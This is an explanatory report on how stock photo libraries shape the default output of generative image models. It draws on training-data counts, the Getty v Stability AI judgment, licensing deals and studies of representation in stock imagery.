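# How commercial stock photo and video libraries shape the defaults of generative models

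## What are stock media archives, and how could one set a model's values?

A stock library is a commercial collection of images or footage that customers license for reuse, with captions and keywords for search. Getty Images, Shutterstock and Adobe Stock are well-known examples. Text-to-image and text-to-video models, which turn a written request (a prompt) into a picture or clip, are trained partly on such material. The question is how far the stock industry's conventions carry over into the models' output.

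A user who asks for "a photo of an engineer" specifies only an occupation and a medium. The resulting picture will also show a person of some apparent gender, age and skin tone, perhaps in a hard hat or an office shirt, in daylight or studio light, smiling or frowning. A photograph can hardly leave out such details, so the prompt is underspecified, meaning that it omits attributes the picture must have. A model's default for an attribute is what it tends to show when the prompt doesn't mention that attribute.

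Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, set out an early framework for dealing with details that prompts leave out. Some are too ordinary for people to think of mentioning, such as that people wear clothes or where the light comes from. Others depend on place: "a man counting money in a car" needs a currency, and a steering wheel on one side or the other. They suggest that a model could avoid some of these choices by drawing a stick figure, turning the person away from the viewer, or returning a varied set of pictures. Otherwise, they expect it to fall back on correlations in its training data. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, give further illustrations, though not measurements, including a doctor shown as a man in a white coat and a child shown smiling outdoors in neat clothes. They argue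 that the usual evaluations miss what the model added because they check whether a picture contains what the prompt requested.

### How a stock library works

Photographers and videographers, known as contributors, upload their work to a stock library, where customers search it, pay for a licence and download what they need. The contributor gets a royalty that typically depends on downloads, according to *Anticipated Acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), in which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Getty's proposal to buy Shutterstock. Getty has since dropped the deal, according to the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026). Getty Images works with more than 600,000 content creators, and Shutterstock had over 1.3 million paying stock customers in 2024. The buyers include advertising firms, publishers, design agencies,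 small businesses and freelancers, and when the CMA surveyed them, they most often bought pictures for advertising. About half named the range of images as an important reason for choosing a supplier, and about a third named price. Contributors therefore earn money by predicting which images many customers will want for advertising.

Licences come in a few standard forms. Under Getty Images' *Content License Agreement* (2026), the buyer of a royalty-free picture pays once and may reuse it without limit of time or territory, while a rights-managed picture comes with a price for one specific use, which depends on things like placement and duration. The more important division is between editorial and creative content. Editorial content shows newsworthy events, people and landmarks, and goes mainly to newspapers, broadcasters and websites. Photographers shoot creative content in advance, for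 no particular buyer, and the library keeps it in inventory for advertisements, web pages, textbooks and the like. (The CMA reserves the word "stock" for this second kind.)

The legal difference between creative and editorial pictures is the release, a consent from the person shown or from the owner of the property. Editorial pictures generally lack one, so Getty forbids their use in advertising without special authorisation. The people in creative pictures have usually agreed to appear, and many of them are posing, so a person shown in a hard hat as an engineer may not be one. Getty suggests that buyers who illustrate an unflattering subject with such a picture add the disclaimer "Stock photo. Posed by model."

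Each picture also comes with text, normally a caption and keywords, so that buyers can find it. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish a description, which says what is visible ("seated looking directly at us"), from a caption in the strict sense, which adds what a viewer cannot see, such as a name and a date of birth. News pictures need captions of this kind, while creative pictures often need words for an idea. Meyer, in *"Platform Realism". AI Image Synthesis and the Rise of Generic Visual Content*, borrows a phrase from the art historian Matthias Bruhn, who called stock images "image-concept couplings", staged pictures of general notions made before anyone has a use for them. Getty does not guarantee that its captions and keywords are accurate. Even so, a stock library is already a large collection of pictures paired with text, which is the form of data used to train text-to-image models.

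### How a model learns from pictures and captions

Holderrieth and Erives (2026), in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, lecture notes for a course at MIT, treat generation as sampling. The training pairs are drawn from an unknown distribution p(x | c), the probability of a picture x given its caption c, and the model's task is to produce new samples from it. They explicitly replace the subjective question of how good a picture of a dog is with the question of how likely the picture is under the data. The people who assembled the data therefore influence what counts as a good picture of a dog, even if they didn't intend to.

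Most leading image models do this by diffusion or a close relative of it. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, gives the recipe for the simple case without captions. Take a clean picture x₀, add random noise ε of strength σ, and train a network D to guess the clean picture from the noisy one. In a text-to-image model the network receives the caption as well, and training in effect minimises the average of

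‖D(x₀ + σε, σ, c) − x₀‖²

over pictures, captions and noise. The best guess under this rule is the average of all the clean pictures that fit both the noisy one and the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, asks the network for its guess, moves a little way towards it, lowers the noise and repeats. With a perfect network the results would be samples from the training distribution.

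The same process fills in details that the prompt omits. In an example from *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a dark green letter for the prompt "capital letter a". The prompt didn't specify a colour, but a letter in a picture has to have one. Information about lighting and viewpoint was already readable from the network's internal state early in the process, while clothing, hair and colour became much easier to read later.

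A little algebra shows where the engineer's gender comes from. Let a stand for an attribute that the caption leaves out. Then

p(x | c) = Σₐ p(a | c) · p(x | a, c)

The prompt fixes c, and the training pairs determine the weights p(a | c). Suppose a hypothetical library holds 100 pictures of engineers, 50 of women and 50 of men. The caption writers label 40 of the women "female engineer" and everyone else "engineer". "Female engineer" is a marked caption because it states the attribute, and "engineer" is unmarked. The unmarked caption covers 50 men and 10 women, so a model that reproduced these pairs faithfully would show a man for the prompt "engineer" five times out of six, even though the library has equal numbers of men and women. A user who asked for four pictures would get four men almost half the time.

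This doesn't require the model to prefer men. It returns the common completions for a caption about as often as they occur in the training data. Real models are less literal than the example, because what they learn from one caption affects what they produce for others. Pictures labeled "female engineer", for instance, also affect the results for "engineer". Audit counts for actual engineers are a separate matter.

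### What happens between the data and the product

Developers intervene several times before a user sees anything, and the order matters because a later step can undo an earlier one.

Developers first filter out pairs they judge unfit for training. *Mage-Flow* (2026) cut roughly 10 billion raw pairs to about 1.3 billion, partly by removing duplicates. *Symbiotic-MoE* (2026) lists detectors for watermarks, corporate logos and collages, which would presumably also catch the watermarked previews that stock libraries put online. Other filters use an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores how pleasing an image is. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) dropped every picture that scored below 60 on a predictor called ArtiMuse, and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) raises the minimum score on the same predictor from 60 to 65 as training advances.

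Recaptioning replaces images' original captions with new ones written by a model. For *Lens* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote a long English caption for each of about 800 million images. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) instructs its captioning model to describe the image in detail and not to "imagine, hallucinate or hint at" anything the image does not contain. Recaptioning a stock picture can remove the seller's words from the training set while keeping the picture.

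The main training run comes next, and developers often finish it on a much smaller set of more carefully selected images. For this final stage, *SeFi-Image* (2026) used around 650,000 images that met minimum scores for aesthetics, composition, subject clarity and other qualities.

Preference training then moves the model towards outputs that people, or a reward model that predicts their choices, rate higher. Katirai, Garcia and colleagues (2023) knew of no text-to-image model that used the technique when they mapped the life cycle of these systems in *Situating the social issues of image generation models*, and they listed it as something developers might borrow from language models. The technique has since become common.

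A debiasing layer is the last step, and it runs while the product is in use. It changes the prompt or the sampling to alter who appears in the picture, without changing the training data. Meyer describes how, when asked for a picture of a "family", ChatGPT sent the image generator a longer prompt that added a setting, such as a picnic, and a mention of diversity. The user's picture of an engineer has passed through all of these steps, so no one can tell from the picture alone which step added the hard hat.

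### The claim, and where it could fail

Contributors wanted sales, caption writers wanted their pictures found, and model developers wanted clean data. None of them had to decide what an engineer should look like. An implicit value specification is a choice made for another purpose that settles what a model treats as normal or desirable, without anyone reviewing it as a choice about values. Some would simply call this bias. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) explains the logic for text with an example of two students competing for a scholarship, one with better grades and the other with greater financial need. The prompt does not rank grades against need, so any decisive answer depends on an added criterion, which is hidden in the model if the user has not supplied one. The claim to test is that stock libraries supply such criteria to image and video models in three ways.

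*Captions shape what a model fills in when a prompt leaves out a detail.* People who write stock captions mention what a buyer might search for and omit the rest, so the model learns to associate the omitted features with the plain word. This skew disappears if they omit a feature equally often for every group. If the caption writers in the invented library had left out gender as often for women as for men, "engineer" would have reproduced the library's own mix. Recaptioning may also remove the skew by replacing the sellers' words before training. A captioning model that describes every visible feature leaves few captions with the old omissions, but a five-word prompt then resembles little of the training data, and it is harder to say what the model will fill in.

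*Selection sets who and what is shown.* Libraries hold what contributors expect to sell, and a model can only learn the proportions it meets. The weak point here is that stock pictures share the training set with a great deal else. Let λ be the stock share among the training pictures that bear on the word "engineer", s the proportion of men in those stock pictures, and w the proportion in the rest. In a faithful model the stock pictures shift the default by

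λ(s − w)

compared with training on the rest alone. With a stock share of 10 per cent, and men in 90 per cent of the stock pictures against 70 per cent of the others, the shift is two percentage points. It is zero if the stock pictures are no more lopsided than the web at large, however lopsided both may be. On the other hand λ can differ from one subject to another, so a library that contributes little to the whole training set might still supply much of what a model has seen of, say, business meetings. Rebalancing the data or adding a debiasing layer can cancel the shift too.

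*Visual conventions set what counts as good.* If pictures that sell tend to share a kind of light, framing or expression, a model trained on them will assign that look a high probability, which stands in for quality. Aesthetic predictors and reward models could then favour the same look. But those models learn from ratings, and the raters may not share the taste of someone buying pictures for a brochure, so preference training could pull a model towards images that no library would sell. A model might also produce soft light and tidy backgrounds without any stock pictures in its training data, if the data filter alone favours them.

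## How does stock material get into image and video models?

A developer can copy stock pictures from the open web or pay a library for permission to train on them. A library can also build a generator from its own collection, and a model may learn from another model that was trained on stock material. Most leading developers do not disclose their mix of training data, so the evidence is uneven. The best evidence is about Stable Diffusion, an image model first released in August 2022. Its developers named the datasets they used, and Getty Images later sued Stability AI, one of the companies behind it.

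### Scraping from the web

Stable Diffusion's developers drew on LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each paired with text. The non-profit LAION announced the list in March 2022. It compiled the list by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with "alt text", the hidden description that a web page attaches to a picture. It then filtered the pairs with CLIP, a model trained to relate images and text. Developers have to download the images from the listed addresses before training.

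Stock websites fit this procedure well. According to the High Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in Getty's British case, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, every picture on Getty's websites has its own page, a web address for the image file and an alt-text tag with a caption. Until they buy a licence, visitors see only a preview with a translucent grey banner across it, marked with the name of Getty Images or iStock, a creative library Getty owns. A scraping program therefore collects the picture, the caption and the banner together. Researchers built WebVid, a widely used set of captioned video clips, from stock previews in much the same way.

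Willison (2022), in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, describes the first public attempt to find out where the pictures came from. He and the writer Andy Baio put 12,096,835 of the records into a searchable database and counted them by the domain that hosted each picture. Pinterest's image server came first with 1,043,949, followed by Fine Art America, which sells prints, with 601,106. The stock library 123RF was third with 497,244. Baio's breakdown gives these figures for the commercial stock libraries:

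| Stock library | Pictures in the sample | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 123RF | 497,000 | 4.1% |
| Adobe Stock | 171,000 | 1.4% |
| Dreamstime | 35,000 | 0.3% |
| iStock | 23,000 | 0.2% |
| Depositphotos | 22,000 | 0.2% |
| Getty Images | 15,000 | 0.1% |
| VectorStock | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Shutterstock | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Together they supplied about 783,000 pictures, or 6.5 per cent. Baio also counted PhotoShelter, which hosts photographers' own archives, and Unsplash, which gives pictures away; including them raises the share to 7.6 per cent. In the earlier invented example, men were in 90 per cent of the stock pictures associated with the word "engineer" and 70 per cent of the rest. If stock supplied 6.5 per cent of those pictures, it would shift the model's default towards men by 1.3 percentage points.

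These 2022 figures come from a small sample of the data. It was about 2 per cent of the 600 million images used to train the three most recent versions of the model at the time, and 0.5 per cent of the 2.3 billion used initially, according to Baio's *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images…* (2022). The sample included only images that an aesthetic predictor had scored at 6 or higher, so its mix of domains may differ from that of the full set.

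A count by domain also misses stock pictures that appear on other sites. When a dentist buys a picture of a smiling patient and puts it on the practice's website, it is counted under the dentist's domain. Pinterest users can pin pictures from anywhere, and those are counted under Pinterest. Baio found a similar gap for ArtStation, where artists show their portfolios. The site itself supplied 6,292 images, but another 2,740 on other domains had "artstation" in their captions. Correcting the count would probably raise the share of stock pictures, because they are made to be used on other people's pages, but nobody knows by how much.

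### What the Getty case established

Getty sued Stability AI in January 2023, and the High Court gave judgment in November 2025. Stable Diffusion's training began with LAION-2B-en, the English-language part of the list. For the purposes of the case, Stability admitted that LAION-2B-en included about 12.3 million items from Getty's websites. That is about 0.5 per cent of its 2.3 billion entries. Getty and iStock together made up 0.3 per cent of Baio's sample, a similar share even though that sample had been through more filters.

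Developers filter the list before training, so a picture on it may not be used. The judge declined to make a finding on how many Getty pictures they had used, partly because nobody had shown how effective the filters were. Stability did accept that several versions of its model, up to Stable Diffusion XL in 2023, were each trained on at least one of 17 sample works that Getty had put forward.

The most striking evidence was that Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with a Getty or iStock watermark, often distorted. The two sides' technical experts agreed that this happened because the model had been trained on pictures with the watermark. They also thought it likely that the watermark had appeared on a diverse set of training pictures with different captions. If it had been on a single picture repeated many times, the model would have memorised the whole picture instead of the watermark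 alone. A watermark is unusually good evidence because it shows which library it came from, while soft light or a confident smile in a generated picture could have come from anywhere on the web.

Some prompts that produced watermarks named a type of picture that iStock or Getty supplies in bulk. Users got iStock's watermark from "vector art" and Getty's from "news photo". But a watermark also appeared for "photo of two girls hugging", which contains no reference to stock or news, and a user who asked for a Japanese temple garden reported that half the results had something like Getty's grey stamp.

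Some forum posts quoted in the judgment concern defaults. One user of version 2.1 wrote that watermarks "come up pretty often when you don't specify any style". Another repeated the "vector art" prompt with "trending on ArtStation" added, and only one picture had the iStock logo. These are uncontrolled anecdotes, but they fit a mechanism in which the model, given no style, falls back on whatever commonly goes with the remaining words, and mentioning a different source makes stock-like output less likely.

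It is unclear how often the models produced watermarks. Stability admitted that the incidence in version 1 was "non-trivial". It tested version 2 in two experiments, with 1,000 and 525 prompts, and found a single picture with distorted watermarks. The judge gave these tests little weight because they were small compared with the number of pictures that people generate, and accepted other examples from real use. Version 2 did produce watermarks, but probably rarely.

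From version 1.2 of Stable Diffusion onwards, the developers filtered out any training picture with an estimated chance of more than 50 per cent of having a watermark, but watermarks still appeared in the output. Getty found no case from ordinary use of Stable Diffusion XL or version 1.6, both from 2023, and the judge inferred that the filter had become good enough to prevent them. A good filter reduces the share of stock material by removing watermarked previews, but it cannot recognise a clean copy on a customer's website. Without watermarks in the output, it is much harder to tell how much stock material remains in the training data.

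Getty won little in court. The judge found trade mark infringement for some iStock watermarks generated by version 1 of Stable Diffusion and some Getty watermarks generated by version 2, and called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Its remaining copyright claim failed because the judge found that Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce the pictures and so is not an "infringing copy". This is consistent with the evidence about influence, since a model can learn from a picture what usually goes with a word without keeping a copy of it.

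The case is not over, and Getty was due to argue the copyright point before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Other photographic businesses have since filed their own suits. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports on a suit by Evox Productions, an automotive photography company, which alleges that Stability, Runway and DeviantArt trained on at least 100,000 of its car pictures without permission. If the allegation is true, the collection is tiny beside the whole training set but could still matter a good deal for how the models depict cars.

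### Licensing to developers

Developers can also pay for stock material. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes Shutterstock as especially active in seeking partnerships with AI companies, and names Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI as partners. The list does not show how many pictures each company received or which models were trained on them.

A licence can give a developer better text than scraping does. Wolff (2025), in *The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI*, notes that libraries now license metadata for AI training along with the files. A scraper gets the alt text, which on Getty's sites is the caption. The licensed metadata also includes keywords, which may give a person's gender, ethnicity, age, hair colour and tattoos, as well as the mood or idea the picture is meant to convey. The developer can choose which of this text to train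 on. If the keywords are included, a picture titled only "engineer" might also come with the word "woman", which the title leaves out. Wolff shows that this text is for sale, but not what any developer did with it.

Licensing could also supply far more pictures than scraping previews. *Getty scraps $3.7bn Shutterstock merger over UK conditions* (Dina, 2026) reports that Shutterstock's library holds some 450 million images. If a developer licensed all of them and added them to 1.3 billion other pictures, the size of the filtered Mage-Flow dataset, stock would make up about a quarter of the total. With the same invented gap between 90 and 70 per cent men, the default would shift by about five percentage points instead of 1.3. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this, but the calculation shows why the 2022 counts are a poor guide to a model whose maker has a licensing agreement.

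The amount developers pay for training data is also hard to determine. For Shutterstock, Wolff cites a December 2024 *Business Insider* report with a headline about revenue of over $100 million, "thanks in part" to the company's AI image generator. Because some of that revenue is attributed to the generator, the figure can't be taken as what developers paid for training data.

Getty has a different kind of agreement with OpenAI, which lets OpenAI show pictures from Getty's library in ChatGPT and AI search. Fielding (2026) reported it in June in *OpenAI signs deal to show Getty's images in ChatGPT results*. Getty already had a similar arrangement with the search company Perplexity. The exact terms of the OpenAI agreement are not public, but Gould writes that it does not allow OpenAI to train any of its tools on Getty's content. News of a deal between a library and an AI company is therefore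 not in itself evidence about training data, since a ChatGPT user may see a Getty photograph among search results without the agreement affecting what OpenAI's image generator produces.

Photographers often know no more than the public about which pictures were used to train a model. Gould cites surveys by DACS, a British society that collects copyright fees for artists, in which nearly two-thirds of visual artists did not know whether developers had trained AI on their work. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to disclose more about their training data, but Britain has no comparable law.

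### Generators from the libraries themselves

The link between stock and model is clearest when a stock library builds the model. In 2023 Getty launched two generators developed with the chip company NVIDIA, one under its own name and one under iStock's. According to the High Court, whose description of the business follows Getty's own submissions, Getty trained them on its creative library. Their training pictures of engineers, for example, were therefore made for sale and included no news photographs.

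The stock share λ is 1 for such a model, so no other pictures change the library's proportions. The libraries' own generators are therefore the natural place to look for the influence of stock, although a difference between one of them and a web-trained model could still come from the architecture, the captions or later training.

Adobe describes its generator, Firefly, as trained on Adobe Stock together with openly licensed and public-domain pictures. The share of stock is evidently large, though Adobe does not give a number in that description. Shutterstock also offers a generator, but that alone does not show what the generator was trained on, because a library can put its name on a product that runs on another company's model.

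Libraries have a legal reason to train this way. Getty calls its generator "commercially safe", and Wolff explains that image companies want models without the legal problems of those that rely on scraped data. Creative pictures suit that purpose because they usually come with releases. Choosing them for copyright reasons also determines which engineers, families and offices are in the training data, and therefore what counts as normal for the model. That choice fits the idea of an implicit value specification rather well.

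### Second-hand routes

Stock material can influence a model whose developer never licensed or scraped a stock picture. One easily documented route is building on an existing model. Anyone can download the early versions of Stable Diffusion and train them further on different pictures. By one estimate in the court's evidence, from *Everypixel Journal* in 2023, users had uploaded up to tens of thousands of models based on it. Each of these starts from what the original learned, including what it learned from stock pictures. How much of that survives depends on how long the further training lasts and what it covers. Teaching the model to draw a particular cartoon character, for example, probably changes little about how it depicts a business meeting.

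Similarly, distillation trains a new model, usually a faster one, to imitate an existing one. Stability distilled Stable Diffusion XL Turbo from Stable Diffusion XL, and the company admitted that XL's training data included Getty pictures. A good imitation should reproduce many of the older model's defaults, though the case did not measure whether it does. By contrast, Stability trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 from scratch, so it inherited nothing directly from version 1.

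Stock material can also influence a generator indirectly, through other models used to build it. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP as a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers the image network can use. LAION had already used CLIP to choose which pictures went on its list. OpenAI, which made CLIP, has not published the pairs it trained on. If stock pictures were common among them, CLIP would tend to associate a phrase like "business meeting" with stock pictures of meetings. It might then have skewed Stable Diffusion towards such pictures twice, once when LAION selected them and again when the model processed a prompt. A ready-made text encoder could bring the influence of web data even to a generator trained only on licensed pictures.

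Captioning models may also pass the habits of stock captions on to pictures from elsewhere. GPT-4.1, the captioning model for *Lens*, comes from OpenAI, one of the Shutterstock partners on Gould's list. It may have learned from stock descriptions what to mention about a picture. This assumes that GPT-4.1 trained on such descriptions and that its instructions didn't override the habit. There is no public evidence for either assumption.

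Stock material may also enter models indirectly, through pictures generated by earlier models that trained on it. The *Everypixel Journal* estimated that the Stable Diffusion family had produced 12.59 billion images by August 2023, and people have posted many of them online, where later scrapers can find them. Some developers also generate pictures specifically for training. A generated picture has no stock library's address and usually no watermark, so neither Baio and Willison's count nor a watermark filter would identify it as derived from stock. This route is plausible and probably growing, but its size is unknown.

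### The libraries in late 2026

Getty and Shutterstock, the companies whose pictures are at issue, are under strain. They announced a $3.7 billion merger in January 2025. American regulators cleared it, but Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, would accept it only if Shutterstock sold its global editorial business. Getty's board voted unanimously to withdraw from the merger and planned to end the agreement on 6 July 2026, according to Dina.

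On 21 October Getty filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while it restructures its debts. The filing covers some of the group's American companies, and creditors had until 30 November to vote on the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Getty Images Files for Chapter 11 as Creditors Weigh Restructuring* (2026). Existing shareholders would receive nothing. Law360's *Getty Images Files Ch. 11 Case With More Than $1B Of Debt* reports that the new investment is $533 million and that a majority of creditors supported the plan. The plan would give ownership to the Getty family and Koch, according to Schrader's *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware* (2026), and the company told contributors it would keep paying royalties.

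Stout's *Getty Images Chapter 11* attributes Getty's bankruptcy filing mainly to debt and legal bills, with AI also eroding margins. A library short of money has a reason to sell training licences, but also a reason to hesitate, because buyers may use the material to improve products that compete with its own. If more libraries decide to sell, stock pictures could make up a larger share of the training data for new models even as fewer people buy them for brochures.

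## What do stock libraries select for, and who appears in them?

Photographers, libraries and customers decide which stock pictures are available for developers to scrape or license. Their reasons are commercial and legal, and most favour cheerful, tidy scenes that many different customers could use. Following a photograph of an engineer from the shoot to the sale shows how this selection works.

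### From the shoot to the sale

Before photographing an engineer, a stock photographer has to guess whether the picture will sell, and past sales are the obvious guide. Yuri Arcurs, who calls himself the world's number one stock photographer, told d'Arc Taylor in *Yuri Arcurs* that he was a psychology student when he joined Shutterstock in about 2005. He studied which pictures customers bought repeatedly, compiled statistics on what made them sell, and made $10,000 a month for the next three months. He now has a team of 100 in Cape Town, and many of his pictures show people in business casual smiling at their laptops.

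Photographers can also copy each other. Mayes, a trade insider, complains in *Stock Photography* that photographers and production departments watch their rivals and produce millions of copies of the same thing, with small changes of style or ethnicity. The piece is a polemic and gives no counts. But if a photographer restages a best-selling picture of an engineer with a model of another ethnicity, a training set drawn from the library would gain some variety in who appears, while the hard hat, smile and lighting would stay the same.

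Next the photographer needs someone who will pose and sign a release. *When corporations come to define the visual politics of gender* (Aiello and Woodhouse, 2016) draws partly on interviews with 40 photographers who license work through Getty. Of the six whose pictures were in the set the article examines, some photographed friends and their own children, some cast models and turned real workplaces into sets, and some looked for people who actually did the job, including female engineers and boat builders. Stock pictures can therefore show real engineers, but the need for a release excludes passers-by who never signed one and people who don't want their face in an advertisement. It also makes crowds harder to photograph for stock, because everyone recognisable has to agree.

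Photographers also usually avoid or retouch company names on helmets, famous buildings and murals, because showing them may require the owner's permission. iStock, in *Navigating the Risks of AI‑Generated Images in Stock Photo Libraries*, warns advertisers about pictures that contain logos or recognisable characters without authorisation. Removing such details also makes commercial sense, since buyers in Lisbon and Toronto can both use a picture of a building site that could be anywhere. As a result, stock pictures of workplaces tend to lack the signs, brands and local equipment that fill real ones.

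The library's reviewers then typically reject pictures that are too small, out of focus, noisy or badly exposed. A photograph taken in a bright office passes more easily than one taken in a dim workshop, so some of the difference between stock and everyday photography exists before any developer applies an aesthetic predictor.

Barnett (2021) explains in *How Getty and Shutterstock are combating algorithmic bias* that pictures that customers have downloaded more often are more likely to appear at the top of search results. Andrea Gagliano, then Getty's head of data science, acknowledged that downloads of pictures that reinforce stereotypes help determine what many other users see. Buyers choose mainly from the pictures they see first, so an early lead in downloads can grow. Photographers know this, and Aiello (2016), in *Taking Stock*, describes some who tried to manipulate the ranking of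 pictures in searches for "cheese".

Finally, a picture usually has to sell many times to earn much. Smith (2023) reports in *A Seismic Stock Shift* that a photographer may earn as little as a few cents from a small licence, or $100 or more from an extended one. This favours pictures that suit many customers, such as one of an engineer that could illustrate safety training, a recruitment page or a bank loan. Smith gives the example of a picture of a man holding his head in front of a laptop, which people have downloaded nearly 300,000 times from the free site Unsplash. Viewers tire of pictures they see everywhere, however, which works somewhat against this preference. The stock portraits of András Arató, a Hungarian engineer, became so familiar that they turned into a joke under the name "Hide the Pain Harold".

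Ranking and repeat purchase affect a model less directly than the earlier steps do. A developer that licenses a whole library gets every picture, however low it ranks and however rarely it sells. A scraper that collects pictures from customers' websites gets them in numbers closer to their sales. Suppose a library has one picture of a male engineer and 20 of female engineers. Two hundred customers put the picture of the man on their websites, and each picture of a woman appears on one customer's website. A scraper would find 220 pictures, 91 per cent of them of a man, although 95 per cent of the library's pictures of engineers show women. Removing duplicates would restore the library's proportions if the software recognised copies that customers had cropped or recoloured.

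### Pictures made to fit a category

Media scholars studied the stock business long before anyone trained models on its pictures. The best-known account is by the sociologist Paul Frosh. His article *Inside the image factory* (2001) traces the modern industry to the 1970s and 1980s and analyses it through two of the trade's own terms, "success" and "meaning". It treats stock both as a system for producing culture and as a way of representing the world. *The image factory* (Frosh, 2003) extends the study to the wider "visual content industry", which, according to the book, produces about 70 per cent of the images that define consumer cultures. That figure is more than 20 years old and concerns advertising and marketing, so it can't be used to estimate the share of stock images in a scraped dataset.

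The book's argument about classification is its most relevant part for text-to-image models. *IA y bancos de imágenes* (Freixa, Redondo-Arolas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which Frosh calls the close tie to classification the most striking feature of stock images. He argues that they represent reality through the selective categories of advertising. A stock photographer often begins with a word that customers search for, such as "teamwork", and arranges people to illustrate it. The resulting picture matches its word unusually well, which is convenient for training, but it shows an advertiser's idea of teamwork.

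Aiello and Woodhouse use the work of David Machin, who studies visual communication, to explain how a picture in an image bank, the scholars' usual name for a stock library, shows a type of person. The setting and activity are vague, so viewers recognize the type by a few typical attributes, often props. A hard hat and a tablet, for example, can identify a woman against a pale wall as an engineer. The props needn't be exaggerated, because there is little else to look at. This may explain why an engineer in a generated picture might wear a hard hat indoors, since in a stock picture the hat can be the main evidence of the person's job.

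Aiello and Woodhouse studied Genderblend, a theme that Getty launched in September 2014 to promote less conventional pictures of gender. At the time of their study, the keyword returned 374 images. They found that women in traditionally male jobs and men caring for babies appeared mostly in busy, realistic workplaces and homes, while transgender, androgynous and other queer people appeared mostly in studio shots or tight portraits against plain backgrounds. These pictures drew attention to tattoos, muscles, wrinkles and chest hair. They seldom showed people at work or with a family, two of the most important subjects in the stock business.

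The analysis is a close reading of a small set of pictures and the publicity around it, with no count of how many fell on each side. The pictures are also more than ten years old. But the analysis does identify a gap that head counts miss, since a library can add pictures of a group and still leave that group out of most of its scenes. A model trained on such pictures could learn to draw a transgender person when asked for one, but have almost no examples to learn from for a transgender engineer at work.

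### Counting the people

The largest count of people in stock pictures comes from an art project by Michael Mandiberg. In *Topic 32, Pose 13, Gesture 2 (shock, surprise, mouth, etc.)*, Mandiberg describes writing code that downloaded 130 million pictures of individual people, with their metadata, from every stock website the artist could find. Mandiberg said in an interview for CSI Today's *Michael Mandiberg's Taking Stock Seeks Deeper Insight into Stock Images* (2025) that about two-thirds of the pictures show women and most show young white people smiling happily.

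Most of the pictures were by North American and European photographers, and most of those were made in former Soviet countries in Eastern Europe. Ukraine and Russia each produced more than twice as many as the United States. Fewer than 10 per cent of the pictures from these countries include anyone of an ethnicity other than white. Part of the skew in who appears in stock may therefore have little to do with what advertisers ask for, because photographers hire people who live nearby, and many photographers live in places where most people are white. But a photographer in Kyiv who sells mostly to American advertisers still has reason to think about what they want.

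Software sorted the pictures into 64 topics by their keywords. The three largest, in order, were clothing, business, and "finger, gesture, point", which shows people pointing at blank spaces or holding phones with empty screens. Few people do this in daily life, but the gap lets customers add a slogan or a product. Mandiberg thinks that AI is learning from these pictures that people make the gesture all the time. The project only counted stock pictures and didn't test this on any model.

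Mandiberg's code makes each print by merging 64 pictures from one topic into a single ghostly figure. The one for "business, corporate, executive" has short hair, a trace of a moustache, and a suit and tie, while the one for "fashion, beautiful, pose" has lipstick and long hair. Each print is weak evidence of how many of the executives are women, because it uses only 64 pictures and the code chose them for their similarity. But it is a useful warning about the two-thirds figure, because a collection in which most people are women can still show mostly men as executives or engineers, and a prompt for an engineer draws on the pictures of engineers.

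*AI, Stock Photography, and Image Banks* (Redondo-Arolas, Codina and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller study from Barcelona, compares ordinary stock with generated pictures. It covers 600 images, 150 from each of four sources. Shutterstock and Getty supplied photographs. Lexica, a searchable collection of images made with Stable Diffusion, and the AI section of Adobe Stock supplied generated images. Freixa and colleagues, who are the same team, explain the method. They searched each source for "Photography of a smiling person" followed by "in a landscape", "in the city" or "on the beach", and took the first 50 suitable images from each search. They coded each image for gender, age, ethnicity, visible disability, signs of beauty standards such as make-up, and what the person was doing.

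Like Mandiberg, they found that the photographic libraries overrepresented women. The generated collections were closer to an even split. People with European features dominated both kinds of collection, though the generated images included slightly more Black people. The generated people were also younger, while the photographic libraries showed more middle-aged adults. None of the 600 images showed a person with a disability.

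None of the 600 images showed a visible disability, so someone who searched for a smiling person without mentioning disability was very unlikely to see one near the top of the results. The finding is weaker evidence about the collection as a whole. If one picture in 200 showed a disability, a random sample of 600 would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing none, but the researchers took the top results instead of a random sample, and many disabilities don't show in a photograph.

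The wording of the searches limits some of the other findings. Because the researchers included a smile in their searches, their sample can't show how often people in stock images smile otherwise. They also report many leisure activities and few professional roles, which would be expected in pictures of people at the beach. They counted any departure from a proportional spread across their categories as a possible bias, though they could have chosen other baselines.

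Song (2021), in *Investigating representational biases in stock photo website search results*, compared pictures of occupations on Shutterstock with two standards, American employment statistics and equal representation of all groups. Song found skews in perceived race and gender against both, to different degrees. The choice of standard can determine whether a group counts as overrepresented or underrepresented. If women held 15 per cent of the jobs in an occupation and appeared in 40 per cent of its stock pictures, the library would overrepresent them relative to employment statistics but underrepresent them relative to equal representation.

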